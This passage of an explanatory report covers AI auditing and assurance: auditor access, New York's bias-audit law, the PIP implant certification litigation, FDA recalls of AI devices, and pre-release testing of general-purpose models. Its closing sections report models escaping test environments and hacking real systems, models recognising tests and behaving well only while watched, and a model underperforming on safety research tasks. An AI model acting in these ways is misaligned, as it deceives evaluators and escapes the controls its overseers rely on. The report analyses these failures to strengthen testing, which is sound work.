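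| Some internal values ("grey box") | See, for example, how much each answer added to a score | The number of past addresses causes many of the wrong flags | How the tool treats combinations of answers that nobody has submitted |
| The complete model ("white box") | Inspect, analyse and retrain the model | The combination of answers that lowers a score most | Whether the past investigations behind the model were fair |
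| Documents, data and staff ("outside the box") | Read the code, training data and internal test results, and question the developers | The company tried 50 versions and reported only the best | Whether the released tool behaves as the documents describe |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, because a limited number of them can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Suppose a tool uses 20 yes-or-no answers, which allow about a million combinations. An auditor with 10,000 queries could try only about 1% of them. If the tool simply adds up points for each answer, an auditor who can read the points will find the worst combination in minutes. A provider that knows the test cases can also deceive an auditor who has only query access, by correcting the tool's output on those cases and leaving the underlying fault in place.

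*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, because the outputs are concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, whatever kind of model it contains. Queries also expose fewer trade secrets than deeper access does. Casper and colleagues' position is compatible with this, since they want auditors to have further access in addition to queries.

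For the benefits tool, an auditor would probably learn more from the training data and the staff than from the complete model. Amsterdam could inspect Smart Check's model, but this did not warn the city that the pilot would fail. The labels on the training cases gave a better clue. White-box access would matter more if the tool included a language model to read letters, because nobody can read such a model like a list of points, but Casper and colleagues call the methods for interpreting these models imperfect.

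Readers of an audit report need to know what access the auditor had. In Kim and colleagues' method, one of the four possible overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so a provider that withholds its data cannot get a good grade just because the auditor found nothing wrong.

Providers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. Auditors can work at the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under contracts with penalties for disclosure. They can also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the provider can then run them on the real ones. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

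### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, adds that information about the audit must be public and that candidates must receive notices.

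The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get the group's "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

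US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might break others.

The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as selection. In the earlier example of unequal error rates, the benefits tool flagged 24% of foreign nationals and 12% of citizens. If selection means payment without an investigation, the rates are 76% and 88%, and the impact ratio is a comfortable 0.86. Yet among people with correct forms, foreign nationals are still more than twice as likely as citizens to have their payments delayed.

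Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found that many used poor data. About 16% of the audit reports relied on invented or other test data instead of records from real use, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

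In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 of 120, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If they were all women whom the tool selected, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it requires the missing applicants to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

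### Why did so few employers publish an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software to rank the same applicants and only one would need an audit, because the other could describe the score as one factor among several, with no more weight than the rest. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot know whether the employer uses no such tool, considers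 itself exempt or is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* calls this situation "null compliance".

Employers also have a financial reason to interpret the law narrowly. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published audit that shows a low ratio could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. The employers that published may therefore be mostly those with good results. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, but in the larger collection Gerchick and colleagues examined, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

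The enforcing department did little to correct this. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also found only one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

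In August 2026, the Comptroller raised a similar concern about the city's own AI tools. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which tools they use.

The AI Act lets fewer providers stay silent, because those that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must register their systems. But if a provider decides that its system falls outside Annex III, it registers nothing, and outsiders face the same uncertainty as in New York.

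### When the audited company pays

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. This does not prove favouritism, because employers might have withheld reports of failed tools, but a pass is weak evidence if failures are never made public.

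Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 20,000 euros a year from the provider of the benefits tool and expects to keep the contract for five years. Failing the tool could cost the auditor 100,000 euros. If the auditor passes a bad tool, there is a 10% chance that somebody traces the error to the audit, which would cost the auditor 300,000 euros in damages and lost clients. The expected cost of a false pass is therefore 30,000 euros. Many auditors are honest anyway, but they have a financial incentive to pass a bad tool. A regulator could protect the auditor's contract after an honest fail, or raise the chance of detection above one in three.

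### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, manufacturers also choose and pay the notified bodies that certify their products. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had its quality system certified by the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Around 2000, PIP began filling some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP kept the silicone purchases out of its business records and falsified invoices. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time the authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt that year, so many victims looked for someone else to sue.

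Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed in 2012, claimed 40,000 euros from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It had never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It had the power to do these things, and under what the judges called a "duty to be alert", it had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules.

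The judges also held that certification exists to protect patients, but the directive did not set out when patients could claim compensation from a notified body, so this was left to national law. The duty to carry liability insurance did not by itself give patients a right to sue.

National courts then reached different results. In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) ruled out a claim based on TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP. In the same ruling, the court accepted that a notified body can be liable outside contract, according to *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020), a notice from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe.

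French courts were harder on the certifier than the Court of Justice was. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, reports that France's highest civil court considered it a fault not to review PIP's records of raw materials, which might have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that in 2024 the same court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the facts.

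TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) defends the firm by noting that criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. This fairly describes what the law then required, but the law was flawed because checking procedures works poorly against a client that falsifies its records, and announcing each visit gives the client time to do so.

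An AI provider could deceive an auditor in a similar way, by showing test reports for one version and selling another, or by deleting the runs that failed. The auditor of the benefits tool should therefore draw its own sample of applications, test the version the city runs and compare the company's report with the raw results. The AI Act also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but gives victims no express right to claim from these bodies, so national law would probably again decide whether victims can do so.

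### A method and a profession for third-party assurance

Even an independent auditor with full access needs a method, such as the one Kim and colleagues designed. In it, the assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. The assessor then conducts interviews about every stage, from the original reason for using AI to monitoring after release, and collects data, code, models and documents. Finally, the assessor rates the process and the results for each topic on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading" and writes a report with recommendations.

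In their two trials, Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about the document-tagging tool and seven about the housing-aid tool. The interviews revealed problems that querying the tools could not have revealed. Business leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One designer said that not consulting users properly had led to "building something that no one was asking for". The company never deployed the tool, and an outside assessment before development could have saved most of the money spent on it.

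The trials tested only part of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they could not test whether their way of rating results works. The company had already abandoned the tagging tool, and nobody interviewed people in need of housing. Some of the experts warned that different assessors might reach different judgements, and one thought errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system. The accounting firm PwC sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

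The UK government hopes to make such judgements more consistent by creating a profession. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it considered certifying individual professionals or assurance processes, and accrediting assurance firms. It favoured starting with individuals because the standards needed for the other options were still immature. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods and planned a consortium, which it has since launched, to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assessors need from companies.

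A certificate could help a British council identify a competent assessor, but it would not oblige a supplier to share its files. Even a well-qualified assessor can fear losing a client. Financial auditors have the same problem, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest instead of relying on a voluntary code.

### Comparing the remedies

Accreditation, in which a public authority checks the auditors, helps most against incompetence. Each EU state has a national accreditation body that assesses and monitors private assessors. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German body, acknowledges that scholars have criticised leaving assessments to private firms under contract to providers. Accreditation leaves that contract in place. TÜV Rheinland also had an official designation, which required independence and scientific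 expertise. Accreditation also takes time and money, which can keep small specialist firms out of the market. An accreditor can do little without an agreed standard for a good test.

A regulator could deal with the conflict of interest more directly by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on audits of industrial pollution, published in 2013. In the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors. The experiment instead assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because these changes were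 made together, the results don't isolate the effect of random assignment.

Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI system, so the effect might be smaller for benefits tools. A randomly chosen auditor might also know nothing about welfare. The regulator would have to run the scheme well, and New York's enforcement record makes that doubtful. If an audit cost 60,000 euros and five cities of the same size used the tool, it would add only 1.20 euros to the cost of each application in the first year. This remedy has the strongest evidence of all those considered, and a regulator could limit it to tools that can deprive people of income.

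Protected access would let outside researchers test systems without the provider's permission or fear of a lawsuit. Lighthouse Reports could examine Smart Check in depth because Amsterdam cooperated, but a less open city could have refused. The main objection is privacy, since benefit applicants' records should not circulate among universities, but researchers could work from totals, as Lighthouse Reports did. The regulator would also have to vet researchers to keep out fraudsters and competitors. Researchers would still choose what to study and might never examine an obscure tool in a small city, so protected access is useful for checking official audits but cannot replace them.

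Public reports let outsiders check the auditors, but the reports can be hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, partly because New York has no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a public repository, a standard format and a duty to keep earlier versions. A repository would cost little, but compulsory publication gives companies another reason to avoid an audit or look for a lenient one. Lawmakers could protect companies from liability for what they disclose, but this would weaken the claims of people the tool has harmed. It would be better to require every provider of a listed type of tool to file a report, including failed tests, so that none could opt out. The regulator could keep the details of security weaknesses confidential.

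Auditor liability gives auditors a reason to look harder and gives victims someone to sue when the provider has no money. The litigation over PIP breast implants shows how slowly it can work. Eleven years after the fraud was discovered, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had the certified implants (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May 2023, France's highest court confirmed that the certifier had failed in its duties of control and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. But the court also overturned all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the case to a court in Lyon, according to TÜV Rheinland's statement.

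Certifiers object that unlimited liability would make them pay for their clients' frauds. They might raise their fees, hedge their conclusions or stop certifying risky products, and a small AI auditor could go bankrupt after one mistake. Liability limited to specific failures would be fairer and easier to insure. The law would have to list the checks an auditor must make, because the Court of Justice treated unannounced visits and inspections of records as optional when the directive only allowed them. If the auditor of the benefits tool had a legal duty to test its own sample of applications and skipped it, a wrongly flagged applicant could cite a specific breach in court.

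## Does an approval stay valid once the system is in use?

An approval can remain legally valid long after the evidence behind it no longer applies to the system in use. A year after release, the benefits tool may be scoring applicants unlike those in its tests, or the provider may have replaced the version the testers examined.

No benefits tool has gone through the AI Act's procedure yet, so the best evidence comes from American medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI device in 1995. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's list contained 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most are for radiology, and none uses generative AI.

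### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device's class largely determines what its maker must show before selling it (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one in intended use, technology and test performance |
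| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | The device is safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective, on the basis of clinical evidence |

In July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list (96%) had come through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. This route doesn't require a trial on patients. A maker can compare its device with an older one that was itself compared with a still older one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that gaps in the evidence pass down these chains. If benefits tools had a similar route, a company could get clearance by matching an existing tool that nobody had shown to find errors.

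### What the recall studies found

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on past data and those tested in a prospective trial. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices (6.3%). In the United States, a recall can be either a removal from the market or a correction, such as a software fix or new instructions. Lee, Kramer and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within a year of clearance and 8.2% within five years.

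The 60 devices had 182 recall events. Of these, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. This percentage is a share of events, not devices, so a few devices with many recalls could account for much of it. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The estimate adjusts for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

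The study cannot show that missing validation caused the recalls. Some makers may have validated their devices even if the validation does not appear in the public summary. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push listed companies to launch too early, but the figures would also fit if listed companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to report them. A recall also requires somebody to discover a problem, so an untested device that gives wrong answers may never be recalled if nobody notices the errors.

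*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed largely the same devices, 903 in total, up to August 2024, so its results are not independent confirmation. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study (13 of 505), 7.8% for those without one (17 of 218) and 7.2% where the information was missing (13 of 180).

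That threefold difference shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware can fail in ways that a clinical study of the software would not prevent, such as a scanner overheating. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, their model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if the device has a clinical study and 4.9% if it does not. The uncertainty ranges around these figures overlap almost completely. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information is associated with a higher risk of recall, but their rule was lenient, since they counted any factor as a risk if their model gave it at least an 80% probability of being one.

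The adjusted difference could also be too small, because the model adjusted for problems reported after sale, including wrong outputs. If poor testing leads to wrong outputs and wrong outputs lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect of poor testing. Missing validation is therefore a reasonable warning sign for a buyer, but neither study shows how many recalls a compulsory trial would prevent.

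A buyer may not learn much from a reported study either. Of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only four had details of the study's design and only one had results by sex, according to Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

### How an approval goes stale

Even a thorough test loses value if conditions change afterwards and the model is not updated, a problem known as drift. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients so much that the unaltered software was raising spurious alerts. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026) also describes slower causes, such as changes in clinical practice and in how hospitals take measurements.

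Suppose the benefits tool wrongly flags 12% of correct applications from self-employed people and 3% of those from everyone else. If self-employed people submit 10% of the correct applications, the overall false positive rate is 3.9%, which is within the tool's 5% limit. If a large employer closes and their share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 5.7% and exceeds the limit, even though the rate for each group is unchanged. A change in the law can do more damage. If the council raised the savings limit, the tool might keep flagging people for savings that the new rules allow.

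An approval also becomes outdated when the provider updates the system, because the test results apply to the old version. Retraining on recent cases may correct drift, but it can introduce new faults. City staff mostly investigate the applications that the tool flags, so the newest training data contain few examples of the errors it misses. A model trained on these data can miss the same errors.

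Under the law, an unchanged model normally keeps its approval even if the conditions it is used in change greatly, but an updated version may need a new approval. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads European manufacturers to sell models that stay fixed after release. The requirement is meant to protect patients from untested updates, but it can also leave them with an outdated model.

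### How a predetermined change control plan works

Since 2022, US law has addressed this by letting manufacturers get certain changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Having such a plan is part of the FDA's definition of one type of radiology software. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) dates that classification to 24 February 2023. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. A similar scheme for the benefits tool could work as follows.

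1. The provider describes the change: each January, it will retrain the model on the last three years of investigations. The plan does not cover new kinds of data or new uses.
2. The provider sets out the method. Experts re-examine a fresh random sample of 4,000 applications, and both versions score it. The new version must find at least 60% of serious errors and wrongly flag at most 5% of correct applications, both with 95% confidence. The measured false positive rate for citizens or for foreign nationals may not rise by more than one percentage point.
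3. The provider assesses the effects, including the risk of inherited blind spots, and explains how the city can return to the old version.
4. The regulator reviews the plan together with the original application for approval.
5. The provider carries out the update and releases it only if it meets every limit.

Suppose the provider retrains version 2.3 to make version 2.4 and gets these results:

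| Measure | Version 2.3 | Version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors found | 134 of 200 (67%) | 142 of 200 (71%) |
| Correct applications wrongly flagged | 160 of 3,800 (4.2%) | 150 of 3,800 (3.9%) |
| Citizens wrongly flagged | 122 of 3,040 (4.0%) | 95 of 3,040 (3.1%) |
| Foreign nationals wrongly flagged | 38 of 760 (5.0%) | 55 of 760 (7.2%) |

Version 2.4 finds more errors and raises fewer wrong flags overall, but the false positive rate for foreign nationals has risen by 2.2 percentage points, so the provider cannot release it under the plan. The provider can keep version 2.3, revise the update and test it on another fresh sample, or ask for a new approval. If the plan had set only overall limits, version 2.4 would have gone into use with the regulator's advance consent.

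*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for identifying patients with the disease and ruling it out in others. The developers also had to keep every patient in the test data out of the training data and confirm that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

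A plan can cover only changes the provider expects. The provider could not have used this plan to add a new source of income data after the employer closed, even if that had been the best way to reduce wrong flags.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified after release. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider defined in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial.

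The yearly retraining could therefore go ahead without a new assessment if it kept to the plan. Reopening the cases of people who already receive the benefit would change the intended purpose and require a new assessment. Adding a source of income data is harder to classify, because the provider would have to judge whether the change affects compliance. If the city itself made a substantial modification, it would become the provider under Article 25 and take on all of a provider's duties.

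The exception looks like the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes. A provider might write only that it will "retrain the model regularly to improve performance" and argue that this covers almost any change. The FDA reads a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the benefits tool's provider would assess its own plan and carry out any new conformity assessment itself.

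### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider of the benefits tool would depend on the city for most of these data. Investigators examine every flagged application, so a rise in wrong flags should be visible within weeks. A rise in missed cases would take much longer to notice, because nobody routinely examines the applications that the tool does not flag.

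Suppose the tool misses 160 of the year's 500 serious errors, and drift raises this to 330. If experts re-examined 100 unflagged applications a month, chosen at random, they would find about two missed errors a month before the change and three or four after it. Chance could easily produce that difference. Over a year, they would find about 21 before the change and 42 after it. That would be convincing evidence of drift, but by then the city would have paid many incorrect claims.

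Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and normally within 15 days of learning of it (10 if someone has died). It must then investigate and correct the fault. The city must immediately inform the provider of any serious incident it identifies.

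One mistaken delay would probably not count as a serious incident, but unlawful discrimination would. However, the reporting duty does little against discrimination unless someone regularly compares the system's results across groups.

Even in medicine, reports miss many problems. Ren and colleagues looked for their 903 devices in the FDA's database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no match for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports.

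Monitoring can reveal that version 2.4 wrongly delayed hundreds of payments, and the authority can order the provider to correct or withdraw that version. Neither article requires anyone to compensate the applicants or even to tell them. If the logs still exist, the city could use them to find everyone whom the faulty version flagged, but the applicants would still have to rely on the city's goodwill or bring a legal claim to recover their losses.

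### Lighter entry or stricter entry?

In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of image-reading software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would assess the risks themselves and monitor their devices after release.

The best argument for this approach is that recalls are uncommon. Of the 218 devices without a clinical study that Ren and colleagues followed, 201 had no recall. If the missing studies explained the entire unadjusted difference in recall rates, requiring a study for each of these devices would have prevented about 11 recalls, or one recall for every 19 studies. Based on the adjusted one-year predictions, preventing one recall would take about 80 studies. Each study also delays a device that may help patients, and testing before release cannot predict a pandemic.

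But counting recalls understates the value of a study, because a device that does no good may never be recalled. A hospital can also learn from a study whether a product is worth buying, and for the benefits tool that would be the most useful thing to learn from a test.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had looked at every clearance for one type of image-reading software over several years. It had put every application on hold before clearing it, each time partly because of problems with the test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers already had a similar device on the market. The FDA was defending its own role and chose which type of software to cite, and some of the problems may have been gaps in reporting rather than dangerous faults. Still, this is better evidence for review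 before sale than the recall studies, because reviewers found weak evidence before patients depended on the software.

The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a device's mistakes. When software marks a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot know whether it is right without a biopsy. The city has the same problem with missed errors, and monitoring there would also find the fault only after long use. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a further notice on the exemption, dated 16 September, so the April refusal may not be final.

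Easier approval also assumes that someone can monitor AI devices after release. Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to do this, according to the Congressional Research Service. Removing the check before sale while that question is open would leave patients with less protection than either pre-sale checks or later monitoring is meant to provide.

The device evidence supports keeping the entry test and adding monitoring. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective trials or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An expiring approval would suit the benefits tool because it addresses both drift and weak initial tests. A regulator could approve the tool for 18 months and renew the approval only if the tool met the same limits on a random sample of live applications. Providers would object that they cannot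 plan a business around an approval that may lapse, and the city would have to keep enough trained staff to manage without the tool. Keeping those staff is worthwhile anyway, because a city that can no longer screen applications itself will find it very hard to switch off a tool that has stopped working.

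## Can a general-purpose model be assured before release?

Before releasing a general-purpose model, a developer can produce good evidence for particular claims about it, but not for the claim that it functions as designed. The makers of medical devices and benefits tools state what their products are for, whereas a general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many systems. One customer uses it to write software, another to tutor children and a third to read benefit applicants' letters. To show that the model functions as designed, the developer would need a specification for every task, including those that customers have not thought of yet.

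If a model has no stated purpose, testers also have no set of cases to sample at random. The tester of the benefits tool can sample last year's applications. The nearest equivalent for a new general-purpose model is a record of requests to the previous one, but people ask a more capable model for different things.

Developers measure general ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 45.7% for the company's Claude Opus 4.8. Customers can use such scores to compare models, but they do not measure how often either model would misread a payslip.

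### What do testers measure instead?

Testers look at whether the model could help someone do serious damage, whether its safeguards would prevent this, and how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

A dangerous capability is an ability that someone could misuse to cause great harm, such as breaking into computer systems or giving expert help with a biological weapon. Testers can begin with exam questions and then set practical tasks. For example, they can give the model a copy of a real program and count the exploitable flaws it finds. For biology, they can compare how far novices get in planning an experiment with and without the model. They should switch off the model's safeguards for these tests, because an attacker may find a way around those safeguards.

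A capability test shows the least that a model can do. Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks with one attempt at each, and 22 with ten. An attacker can usually try ten times, so 22 is the more relevant figure, and better instructions or tools might raise it further.

Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding misuse classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. In red teaming, testers try to get past these safeguards and count how often they succeed. They also need to count how many harmless requests the safeguards block, because a classifier that blocked everything would stop all misuse but make the model useless.

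Tests of general behaviour check whether the model is honest, follows instructions and stays within its permissions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task. A classifier that screens users' requests would not necessarily have stopped them, because no user had asked for anything harmful.

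### What is a pass worth if the model recognises the test?

Models can sometimes detect a test and may then behave differently than they would in real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Suppose that one in ten models of a certain kind would take seriously harmful actions in use. A test catches 90% of these bad models and passes all the good ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is bad falls from 10% to about 1%:

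0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1%

Now suppose that half of the bad models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test then misses 55% of the bad models, and after a pass the chance that the model is bad is still almost 6%:

0.1 × 0.55 / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 1) = 5.8%

Running the same kind of test 3,000 more times would not solve this, because a model that recognises the first test will probably recognise the rest. The 3/n bound would then apply only to the failure rate in tests. A failed test is still useful evidence because it shows that the model can misbehave.

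Capability tests have a similar weakness if a model does less than its best. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model underperformed on hacking tasks in the same way, its developer might wrongly conclude that it needed no special safeguards.

Testers can reduce the problem by using tasks copied from real work and by watching how the model behaves after release. They can also examine its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, though current methods give only a partial view.

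### From test results to a release decision

Developers publish their main test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. To decide whether to release a model, the developer needs a rule as well as these results. The rule should state which capabilities require which safeguards, and ideally it is set before the tests. Anthropic's decisions during 2026 illustrate the main options.

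| Capability | Safeguards | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the danger threshold | Ordinary | General release | Most earlier models |
| Above it | Strong enough | General release with the safeguards | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Above it | Reduced, so that specialists can use the capability | Access for selected organisations | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Above it | Not strong enough | No general release yet | New frontier models, November 2026 |

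In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company described Fable 5 as similarly capable but released it to the public two months later. Only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the strict biological and cyber safeguards. A capability score alone would therefore not have predicted who got access to either model.

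In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei's explanation, which Johnson quotes, was that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". (Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for an upcoming model, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. That was a separate decision.)

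A classifier that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. Suppose, using invented figures, that people send a model 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them for dangerous help, and the classifier misses 1% of the dangerous ones, so ten get through each day. If the old model gives really useful help in response to one in every 1,000 of the requests that get through, this happens about four times a year. If the new model does so for one in every 20, it happens about 180 times a year. To get back to four, the developer would have to cut the share of missed requests from 1% to 0.02%. A stricter classifier usually blocks more harmless requests too. If the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 0.1% to 1%, the classifier would block about a million a day instead of 100,000.

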